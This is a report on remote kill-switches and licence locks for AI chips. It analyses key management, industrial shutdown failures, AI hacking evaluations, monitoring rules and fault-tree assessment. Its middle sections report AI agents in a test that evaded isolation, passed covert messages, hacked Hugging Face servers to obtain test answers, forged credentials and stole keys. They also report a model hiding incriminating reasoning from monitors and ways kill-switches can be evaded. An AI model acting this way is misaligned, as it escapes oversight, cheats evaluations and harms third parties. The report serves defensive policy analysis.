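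Nvidia has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its argument should still be judged on its merits. Part of it concerns switches that work without the user's knowledge, so that part doesn't apply to a licensing scheme that the law imposed openly. The proposals in Congress concern advanced AI chips, so they would probably not affect the game consoles Nvidia mentions. The claim about single points of failure is more serious because it also applies to open schemes.

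One response to the claim that a single stolen secret would be enough is to split the key among several holders. If any three of five holders must act together to sign, no single burglary, bribe or fire can expose or destroy the key. This protection is weak if the holders use the same software or are under the same government. It also doesn't prevent harm from a bad decision by the quorum, because every chip will obey a properly signed command even if it is a mistake.

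Petrie also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips. Suppose an authority divides a million chips into 20 batches, and each key has a 1% chance of theft. With one key, there is a 1% chance that all million chips are exposed. With 20 independent keys, there is an 18% chance that at least one is stolen, but each theft exposes only 50,000 chips. On average, thieves unlock the same number of chips either way, but separate keys prevent a single theft from making every chip fail on the same day, which is the disaster Nvidia warns about. The benefit disappears if the authority keeps all 20 keys in the same building. Smugglers could also seek out chips from the exposed batch, and 50,000 might be enough for them.

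Defenders of kill-switches can also answer that the single point of failure already exists. The H100 runs important firmware only if Nvidia has signed it, so Nvidia already holds a key that would let a thief write firmware for the chip, including firmware that disables it. This considerably weakens Nvidia's objection that no single secret should have such power. But MSI and customers of AMI held firmware keys too, and their record is a reason not to trust manufacturers with more of them. A licensing key would be another target, probably held by a new organisation.

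The comparison with firmware keys also covers only theft, not loss. If an authority lost its licensing key, honest owners' chips would stop within days, whereas if Nvidia lost its firmware key, the chips it has sold would keep running their current firmware and only updates would stop. Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against a deadman's switch, the design that works best against smugglers. Splitting the key into more shares than are needed to sign makes such a loss unlikely, but it doesn't help owners if the holders refuse to sign.

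## Incident reports: shutdowns that failed, came late or hit the wrong target

Even if its signing key is secure, a stop command still has to reach the machine and stop it in time, and the person who sends it has to be right. The best evidence on these points comes from other industries, where regulators, companies and outside researchers have investigated several shutdown systems that went wrong. Few of these systems resemble a licensed chip, and some use no cryptography, but most of the faults were in parts that an off-switch for AI chips would also need.

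### Triton

A chemical plant often has one set of controllers to run the process and another, the safety instrumented system, to halt it if a quantity such as pressure passes a limit. The safety system does the job of a sealed policy unit with very few rules.

*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes an August 2017 attack on the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical refinery. The intruders had gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers, and they tried to rewrite the controllers' instructions with a program that investigators named Triton. The controllers compared the code on their redundant processors, and some shut the plant down when the copies failed this check. The shutdown prompted the owner to investigate, according to the security company FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017).

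FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers shut the plant by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage (Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*). Without that mistake, the plant could have kept running normally with its safety system under their control. Operators might not have noticed until the pressure rose and the safety system failed to respond. An AI chip with a disabled off-switch would also appear to work normally, because the fault would only show when someone tried to use the switch.

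The comparison that exposed Triton only detects differences between two copies of a program, so identical malicious copies would pass it. Petrie's thousands of blocks have the same weakness if an attacker finds a flaw they all share. The controllers Triton attacked also had a physical key switch that prevents reprogramming in its normal position, but the plant's staff had left it in the position that allows changes. Such a switch can stop a remote intruder, but it wouldn't stop a smuggler, who would have both the chip and the key.

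In April 2019 FireEye disclosed that the group behind Triton had broken into another industrial facility. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that the intruders spent almost a year in the facility's network before they reached the safety workstation. They stole little during that time and concentrated on learning the network's layout. A licensing authority that watched only for stolen data could miss a group like this.

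### Galaxy 15

On 5 April 2010 the television satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands from its operator, Intelsat, but kept transmitting. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, told a United Nations committee that the satellite could rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band, like an "open microphone". As it drifted out of position, it could pick up and interfere with signals meant for neighbouring satellites.

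Intelsat did not at first consider the fault very serious, according to The Space Review. Galaxy 15 was still serving its customers, including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Intelsat was moving a spare satellite into its place. In May, Intelsat tried to shut down Galaxy 15's transmitter and failed.

After that, Intelsat had to wait for the satellite to run out of power. Galaxy 15 used spinning wheels to keep its antennas pointed at the Earth and its solar panels at the Sun, and the wheels needed regular commands from the ground to stay within their limits. Without those commands, the satellite would eventually turn away from the Sun and drain its battery. *Space Security 2011* (2011) reports that Intelsat expected it to stop pointing at the Earth in late July or early August, but had to revise the date repeatedly. The battery ran down on 23 December, 262 days after the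 failure. The software then restarted, and Galaxy 15 began responding to commands again.

Intelsat blamed Galaxy 15's failure on a static discharge that upset its onboard software (*Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie*). Operators moved satellites to avoid interference, and Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* reports that Galaxy 15 passed 15 of them with little disruption.

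The failure left Galaxy 15 unable to respond to commands, but it kept transmitting. A better signature scheme would not have helped, but a deadman's switch might have. If the transmitter had needed a fresh command every seven days, it would have shut off by 12 April. Intelsat's customers would then have lost service unless the spare satellite had already arrived, so the lack of a deadman's switch was an advantage in the first days of the incident.

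The draining battery acted as an accidental deadman's switch, and nobody could predict when it would trigger. An authority that expected smuggled chips to fail eventually for lack of spare parts or updates would not know when they would stop either, whereas a licence counter has a known limit.

### The Starship destruct system

Large rockets carry explosives so that somebody can destroy them if they go off course. A launch officer used to give the order by radio and typically took three to five seconds to decide, a NASA official told the space journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan. On some newer rockets, including SpaceX's Starship, an onboard computer decides in milliseconds.

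On Starship's first full flight, on 20 April 2023, fires cut the connection to most of the booster's engines, and the rocket lost steering and began to tumble. The computer issued the destruct command and all the detonators fired, but the rocket at first stayed in one piece. SpaceX reported, in an account reprinted in SatNews' *STARSHIP UPDATE #2* (2023), that it broke up after an "unexpected delay", 237.474 seconds after engine ignition.

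The length of the delay is uncertain because SpaceX did not publish the time of the command, although the time of the breakup is known precisely. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the delay at about 40 seconds, according to Foust's *Starship after the dust settles*. Fortune (2023), also citing Musk, gives nearly a minute. Those estimates put the command between about 180 and 197 seconds after ignition. An engineer who studied the video frame by frame told O'Callaghan that he saw gas venting just after three minutes, which fits either estimate.

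Musk said the rocket needed more detonation cord, the explosive meant to rupture its tanks, particularly at high altitude. He thought its fall into denser air had probably helped tear it apart. That autumn, O'Callaghan found no official public account of the cause, so the explanation depends largely on Musk's remarks in an online chat for his paying subscribers. The explanation is plausible because the detonators fired but the tanks held.

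SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the system before the next flight. In its letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) cited 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the destruct system. In November 2023 the system destroyed the upper stage of the second Starship at an altitude of about 150 kilometres. The FAA's summary of the 17 corrective actions that followed, quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Closes Starship OFT-2 Mishap Investigation* (2024), lists nothing specific to the destruct system. Gizmodo reports that after another failed flight in January 2025, SpaceX said the system had triggered by itself and the breakup was within expectations. This is the company's own assessment, but together with the lack of such items in the FAA's summary, it suggests that the repair worked.

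Starship's system would have passed a test that checked only whether the computer issued the right command and the detonators received it. Forzani's tests of the Princeton off-switch likewise confirmed that the circuit accepted messages and changed state. To test an off-switch fully, an engineer would also have to run real AI workloads on the chip, send the command and measure how much useful work the chip does afterwards.

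O'Callaghan also describes two rockets with working destruct systems. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course after lift-off and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. A retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that officials chose not to destroy the rocket for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. This is fairly weak evidence because the officer was an outsider describing another country's decision, but the dilemma is realistic. An official who must choose between certain damage now and possible damage later may wait too long.

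The other rocket was Rocket Lab's Electron, on its first test flight from New Zealand in May 2017. Four minutes after launch the ground station lost contact, and a safety officer ended the flight at an altitude of 224 kilometres. Rocket Lab later traced the lost contact to a programming error in equipment on the ground. The officer had followed the logic of a deadman's switch, which acts when a signal stops. That was sensible for a rocket that might have been heading for a town, but it meant that a fault in the ground equipment could end the flight.

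### The Newag trains

Regional railways in Poland couldn't find out why some of their Impuls trains, made by Newag, had stopped running. An independent workshop named SPS had serviced the trains, and according to RAILTARGET, a railway news site, they would not move afterwards. When SPS coupled a working train to one of them to tow it away, the working train stopped too. With more than half of its Impuls trains out of service, Lower Silesian Railways had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one.

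Every day of delay cost SPS thousands of zlotys in penalties, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software. They got the trains running again and reported code that locked a train under certain conditions. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) describes two of these conditions. The code locked a train if a counter showed it had stood still for too many days, or if satellite positioning placed it at an independent workshop. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings credible.

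Newag denies programming its trains to punish customers for using other workshops, and its spokesman has questioned whether the locking code existed. In July 2024, Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (2024) reported that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for €1.37 million. Krechetov and Savenkova added that SPS was preparing a counterclaim and that Poland's competition authority and prosecutors had taken up the matter.

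By March 2026 Newag was pursuing two cases, according to Spider's Web. It wanted more than 6.4 million zlotys in Warsaw for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. The defendants included individual researchers as well as SPS. Newag argues that outsiders who interfere with a train's software could endanger passengers. That concern would be fair if the changes were careless, but Newag accepts that Dragon Sector did not modify the software.

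If the researchers are right, the locks worked exactly as programmed. They checked for signs that a train was in a competitor's workshop, not for danger, and a train could show those signs for innocent reasons, such as a long wait for a spare part.

A lock on AI chips that relied on similar signs could stop many honest owners from using their chips. Suppose an authority locks every chip that stays switched off for 30 days, because smugglers keep chips in warehouses. Of 100,000 chips, 1,000 are smuggled, and 80% of those stay off that long. Another 5% of the honest chips also stay off that long because their owners are moving or repairing them. The rule would lock 800 smuggled chips and 4,950 honest ones, so about 86% of the locked chips would belong to honest owners. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever smuggled chips are rare and the sign is imperfect.

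Secrecy made the Polish stoppages worse. The trains displayed messages about supposed faults, so mechanics had reason to look for broken parts. A chip that displayed the real reason for a stop, such as "licence expired", would save honest owners time. But publishing every condition would also help smugglers, who could get around the 30-day rule by switching their chips on every four weeks.

### Viasat's modems

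Viasat, a satellite internet provider, can send management commands to its customers' modems. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers used such commands to disable tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers entered through a misconfigured device meant to give authorised staff remote access. They then moved through the management network to the segment that operates the modems, and simultaneously sent many of them legitimate commands that overwrote data they needed to connect.

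Viasat first noticed a different problem, a flood of network traffic that modems in Ukraine began sending at 03:02 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Whenever staff forced some of these modems offline, others took their place. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems was slowly falling. At about 04:15, large numbers began to disappear from the network across Europe, and most of the damage was done within about 45 minutes.

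The 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which went on generating electricity under their automatic controls. The European Union blamed Russia. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

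Aerospace America compared Viasat's report with a study from Johns Hopkins University and an independent examination of a disabled modem, and all three agreed on how the attackers got in. The comparison is useful because a company's report on its own failure deserves some suspicion. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne also found a data-wiping program, AcidRain, which Viasat later confirmed the attackers had used. The modems accepted the attackers' commands as legitimate, although the attackers had no authority to send them.

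The attackers' place in the management network gave them enough authority to disable modems without stealing a signing key. The modems could have rejected the commands if they had required signatures from a quorum of keyholders. Limiting the network to 100 disabling commands an hour would also have reduced the damage, to at most 100 modems in those 45 minutes. But an authority with the same limit would need 100 hours to stop 10,000 smuggled chips in a real emergency. Equipment outside the management network would also have to enforce the limit, or the attackers could raise it.

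A factory reset could completely restore the modems, but recovery was slow because Viasat sold through distributors and usually had no direct contact with the modems' owners. By the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. An AI chip stopped by mistake might be as easy to repair in principle, but its owner would still have to wait for someone with the authority to restart it.

### The stolen farm machinery

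That spring, a remote lock in the same war apparently worked as intended. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN that Russian troops had emptied a farm-equipment dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol and sent its 27 machines, worth almost $5 million, more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves could not use the machines because somebody had locked them remotely. Satellite tracking last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt (Farm Equipment (2022)).

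CNN's account of the lock came from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. DW's article and Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* relied on CNN, so they add little independent evidence. A video showed tractors and combine harvesters on trailers, which supports the theft but not the locking. The reports also disagree about whether the dealership (Farm Equipment) or the manufacturer, John Deere (LADbible, 2022), sent the command.

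The same source told CNN that the thieves were trying to break the locks. According to reports from May 2022, the machines were in Zakhan Yurt. The locks seem to have held for the first few weeks, but the reports do not establish whether anyone later managed to start the machines or took them apart for spares.

This is the closest of these cases to a smuggled AI chip. Valuable equipment crossed into territory where its owner could not recover it, and a command made it useless, at least for a time. The lock did not return the dealer's machines, but an export-control authority would be satisfied if the buyer couldn't use the chips. If the machines waited for an "off" command, the lock also depended on the thieves' mistake of leaving the machines able to receive it.

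John Deere also shows why owners distrust such locks. Spider's Web compares Newag with John Deere, which for years blocked independent repairs and threatened workshops with legal action. A manufacturer that can lock a stolen tractor can also lock a farmer's own, and the tractor cannot check whether the lock is justified.

### Sorting the failures

The failures differ in the step at which the shutdown went wrong.

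| What went wrong | Case | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gave the order | Long March 3B, 1996 | Failure to stop | Rules agreed in advance |
| The order was not received | Galaxy 15, 2010 | Failure to stop for 262 days | A deadman's switch |
| The order was received but ineffective | Starship, 2023 | A stop about 40 seconds late, or more | Tests of the whole system under realistic conditions |
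| The condition was wrongly specified | Newag trains, if the researchers are right | Wrongful stop | Published conditions and independent inspection |
| Missing data counted as danger | Electron, 2017 | Wrongful stop | A second, independent source of data |
| Attackers captured the channel | KA-SAT, 2022 | Wrongful stop | Signed commands and a limit on their number |
| Attackers captured the channel | Triton, 2017 | Attempted failure to stop, then an accidental stop | Signed programs and a locked key switch |

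In the Newag entry, whether the lock acted "wrongly" depends on whose interests are considered. Stopping a sound train was an error for the railways, but it would have been a success for somebody who wanted to keep repair work away from competitors. A buyer of AI chips from another country might reasonably ask whose interests a lock on those chips serves.

Signatures would have helped directly only in the two cases where the command channel was captured. On Starship the command was genuine, on Galaxy 15 a genuine command had no effect, and in 1996 nobody sent a command. Spending the whole budget on keys and signatures would therefore leave most of the failures in the table unaddressed.

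Some of the remedies also conflict. A deadman's switch would have silenced Galaxy 15, but the same principle ended Electron's flight, and an expired certificate can stop honest users' devices in much the same way. Rules agreed in advance would prevent an official from hesitating, but they would also remove the official who might notice that the rules did not fit the situation. Better testing, the remedy for Starship, costs money but makes a stop more reliable without making it more likely to happen by mistake.

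### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

Investigators can often examine an incident's equipment and logs, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure is possible. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many failures occurred in total and how many times one could have occurred, and incident reports usually include neither number.

For Triton, the second number is partly known. Triconex controllers protect more than 15,000 sites, according to Cisco, and Triton is known to have attacked one. It would be wrong to conclude that the risk is one in 15,000. Let *N* be the number of sites, *p* the chance that intruders compromise the safety system at a given site, and *r* the chance that the public learns of it. The expected number of public cases is

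*Npr*

With *N* = 15,000, the expected number of public cases is one if *p* = 1/15,000 and *r* = 1, but also if *p* = 1/150 and *r* = 1/100. In the second case, intruders would have compromised 100 sites. The public record is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Triton came to light because its creators made a mistake, which suggests that *r* is well below 1 for more careful attackers.

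The table above lists seven failures because it was compiled to show failures, and successful shutdowns rarely make the news. The ratio of seven failures to one reported success therefore can't be used to estimate how often remote locks work.

Rocket records come closest to a proper count of shutdown failures, because launches are public and the FAA requires companies to investigate mishaps, but the numbers are still small. The destruct system was clearly too slow in one of the three Starship activations described above. SpaceX changed the system after the first activation, so the three cannot properly be combined. Even if they had been independent trials of one unchanged system, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

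The incident reports required by the draft AI Kill Switch Act would improve the count of failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require a record of the shutdowns that worked.

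## Evidence on AI systems as the adversary

Unlike a faulty satellite, an AI system with hacking skills could look for ways around its own shutdown system. Tests in 2026 show that these skills are improving quickly, but they don't show whether a model could defeat a lock on a chip. In the year's best-documented incident, the main problem was that people took too long to order a stop.

### Tests of hacking skill

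The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

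AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to chance. But the later version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. Only six of the test's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

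The simulated networks were easier to attack than a good off-switch should be. They had no active defenders, and AISI gave the models initial network access and didn't penalize them for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

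The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That is mildly reassuring for designers of off-switches, but Astra still solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. The difficulty categories are also only predictions, and Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%).

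Hacking skill matters more because models sometimes attack targets that nobody told them to attack. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. As of 26 October, AISI's blog listed no newer test of hacking skill. AISI had also disclosed that agents in one of its own tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents didn't escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. The incident is therefore evidence of what models may do with access, not of their ability to break security controls.

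### Whether anyone has tested a model on a lock

A brief search found no published test in which an AI model attacked a hardware root of trust or a licence check. Companies or governments may have run such tests without publishing them.

Irregular's challenges come fairly close because they include physical phones and routers with their normal defences. But *FrontierCyber* lists goals such as reading messages or running commands, and leaves embedded systems, where much of the target is firmware, for future versions. The three Astra findings that Irregular describes involve a database, part of a web browser and a phone's text messages.

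The Switch 2 jailbreak is also only indirect evidence, because Codex found a flaw in an app, not in the console's start-up code. None of these results shows whether current models can defeat a chip's off-switch.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a server running a program called Artifactory. They used the server to leave one another messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

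OpenAI attributes the attack to the agents trying to complete their tasks and reports no attempt to prevent a shutdown. The incident is therefore mainly evidence of how long the people in charge took to act.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July response remained unaware of the board |
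| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken control of the package server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |
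| 29 July | One more version from the same model family still running | Shut it down |

OpenAI owned or controlled the computers and could have stopped the test at any time. On 27 June its staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it and decided to let the test continue. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server 14 days later. Even a perfect off-switch in every chip would have made no difference, because nobody would have used it.

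A deadman's switch would probably not have helped either. If OpenAI's chips had needed seven-day licences from an outside authority, the authority would have had no clear reason to refuse one before OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Even if it had refused all renewals from that day, some chips could have run until 28 July.

Even after OpenAI took the threat seriously, it didn't begin stopping the agents until five hours and 34 minutes after the 19 July alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their test environment. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them.

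Staff took longer to find everything that needed stopping. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but they found another version six days later. An operator that doesn't know where every copy is running can't be sure a shutdown is complete, even inside its own company.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the earlier warnings and the shutdown. OpenAI's account is still fairly credible where it is unflattering. The company admits that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the technical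 report.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Under a change made in August, OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

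On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that continuing was safe. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, and the monitors had given that alert the highest priority, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitors detect a problem. With the half hour allowed for a response, an hour could pass before anyone has to act. On 11 July the agents first made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials on their message board. An alert triggered by the break-in could have come too late to prevent them from posting the credentials.

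OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Detecting an incident that the designers have already studied is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next one, and no outside organisation has published a check of the claim.

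Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Overall, Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rule will sometimes stop harmless work, and OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. In a laboratory test, a mistaken pause wastes some research time, so pausing when in doubt is reasonable. Pausing a model that hospitals were using would be harder to justify.

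OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. This would prevent delays like the one on 27 June, but nobody would review the alert first and perhaps recognise a false alarm. Anyone who learned what sets off the monitors could then cause a wrongful shutdown.

### Copies on unlocked chips

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run it. A lock on one company's chips does not stop a copy running on chips without locks. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small stock of unlocked chips might be enough to run a copy.

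Copies most often spread legally, through developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No authority can recall the files. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the gap stays that small, hacking skills that a developer keeps on locked chips today could be available on anybody's hardware within about half a year. AISI's estimate of the gap is rough because it is based on two open models.

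Stealing a model's weights is another way around a chip lock. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began encrypting them with new keys. Its technical report doesn't describe any agent copying a model's weights out of the company. The agents ran programs on other companies' servers, but the models directing them apparently stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled, where a chip lock could have stopped them.

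Stopping the models would not have undone their work. The agents had left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. They had also left a stolen signing key in OpenAI's package server, where agents using a different model found it on 19 July and used it to regain administrator access. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

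Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that powerful AI systems run on many computers and have "no single plug to pull". It describes a 2024 proposal for licensed chips from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which suggested that countries would have to coordinate to put such a mechanism in every advanced chip. Even then, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, unprotected chips would remain in use for years.

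### Whether hardware offers fewer routes

Defenders of hardware locks can still argue that a model would find a lock in silicon much harder to attack than one in software. A model can't physically handle a chip, so it would need a person's help to use the interposers and voltage attacks that work for the chip's owner. On its own, it can attack only through the messages a circuit accepts, and a security block accepts very few. The Princeton prototype has no interface to software on the machine.

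A circuit that only checks a signature, a chip number and a nonce would give AI agents much less to work with than the package server in the July incident did. That server had to store files, fetch others from the internet, manage accounts and run extensions, and the agents found flaws in several of these functions. OpenAI blocked the known routes and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again through another flaw.

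A small interface is also easier to examine. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* describes the firmware module that controls its TDX protection. Untrusted software can reach this module only through a fixed set of functions. Engineers can use formal verification to try to prove mathematically that such code meets its specification. Intel warns that firmware is difficult to verify because it depends on unusual hardware instructions. A proof also covers only the properties that engineers specify.

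Unfamiliarity may help the defender too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on software like their training material, such as popular browsers, and that medical-device firmware is unlike it. The firmware of AI chips is probably unlike it as well, because most of it is secret. But this protection may not last, since according to Irregular, Astra found the text-message flaw by working out how a phone's own components operated.

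The best evidence against the argument comes from attacks by human researchers. Shen and Qin obtained AMD's root seed using only software, and the Fabricked attack also needed no physical tools. These attacks show that a hardware root of trust can have flaws that someone can exploit without touching the chip. Nobody has shown that a model can find such a flaw unaided, but the researchers' success means a designer can't rule it out. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) points out that any defect at this lowest level can undermine trust in the whole machine.

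A model could also attack the organisation that licenses the chip rather than the chip itself. In June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server with a forged credential whose signature was invalid, and in July they stole the key the server used to sign credentials. Either failure would be serious for a licensing authority. The July key was in ordinary server software, so its theft is weak evidence that keys in protected hardware could be stolen. But an authority that renews thousands of licences a day needs an online server, with records and staff accounts that a model could try to alter or steal.

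Software kill-switches have the same weakness. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. Axios quotes the company's claim that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, and eight days later the agents were forging new ones. This kind of switch works only if the agent can't reach the system that issues credentials.

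The case for hardware is therefore strongest for the circuit itself. That case rests on sound engineering reasoning and on Astra's failure against hardened targets, but there is no known test of a model against a licence check. The case is much weaker for the whole licensing system, because moving the check from software into silicon removes many of a model's routes to the chip but leaves the authority's servers and employees as exposed as before.

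## How designers assess whether a switch will work

No AI-chip off-switch has a record of use, so designers have to estimate how one will behave before anyone depends on it. Engineers who build emergency valves and aircraft controls have the same problem, and have developed some methods for estimating how often parts fail by chance and others for estimating how much effort an attack takes. Off-switch designers need both, since either a worn-out circuit or a smuggler could keep a chip running.

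### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted result and works backwards to the events that could cause it. If any one of several events would be enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate. If they all have to happen together, the analyst uses an AND gate. For independent events with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

P(AND) = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into the licence, a meter that measures how much the chip is used, and a throttle that restricts the chip when the licence runs out. An owner can attack any of the three. In the tree below, a smuggler has stolen a version of chip 4711 with two meters and a detector for voltage attacks. All the probabilities are invented.

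Unlicensed chip keeps running: 7% (any of these)

- The chip receives a valid licence (either of these)
  - A thief has copied the signing key: 1%
  - Someone deceives the authority into issuing a licence: 2%
- The chip skips the licence check (either of these)
  - A flaw in the start-up code lets the smuggler replace the firmware: 1%
  - A voltage attack works (20%) and the detector misses it (10%): 2%
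- The smuggler slows both meters (5% each): 0.25%
- The throttle engages but leaves the chip useful: 1%

The designer can use the tree to compare repairs. A third meter would lower the total by about 0.2 percentage points. Halving the chance of deception through stricter checks at the authority would lower the total by almost one percentage point, and might cost less than a new circuit.

The AND gates are the least reliable part of the calculation. The 10% chance that the detector misses an attack may be right for random disturbances, but a smuggler who has practised on a few ruined chips can choose disturbances it misses. The detector then catches none of the attacks, so the probability of that branch rises from 2% to 20% and the total from 7% to 24%.

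The second tree covers an honest owner's chip over one year.

Licensed chip stops: 1.5% (any of these)

- No new licence arrives in time (any of these)
  - The main licence server stays down too long (2%) and so does the backup (5%): 0.1%
  - The authority's records contain an error: 0.3%
  - Too few keyholders are able to sign: 0.01%
- A certificate expires and the authority's server rejects every chip: 0.5%
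- A security block or tamper sensor halts the chip by mistake: 0.1%
- A saboteur triggers the switch: 0.5%

These percentages don't show how many chips would stop at once. Among 100,000 chips, a 0.1% annual chance of a faulty block means that about 100 stop every year. A 0.5% annual chance of an expired certificate means that none stop in most years, but all 100,000 stop in about one year out of 200. The designer should therefore record the number of chips each event would stop at once, as well as its likelihood.

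Designers also need to check every change against both trees. The backup server lowers the second total, but its copy of the signing key adds a branch to the first tree.

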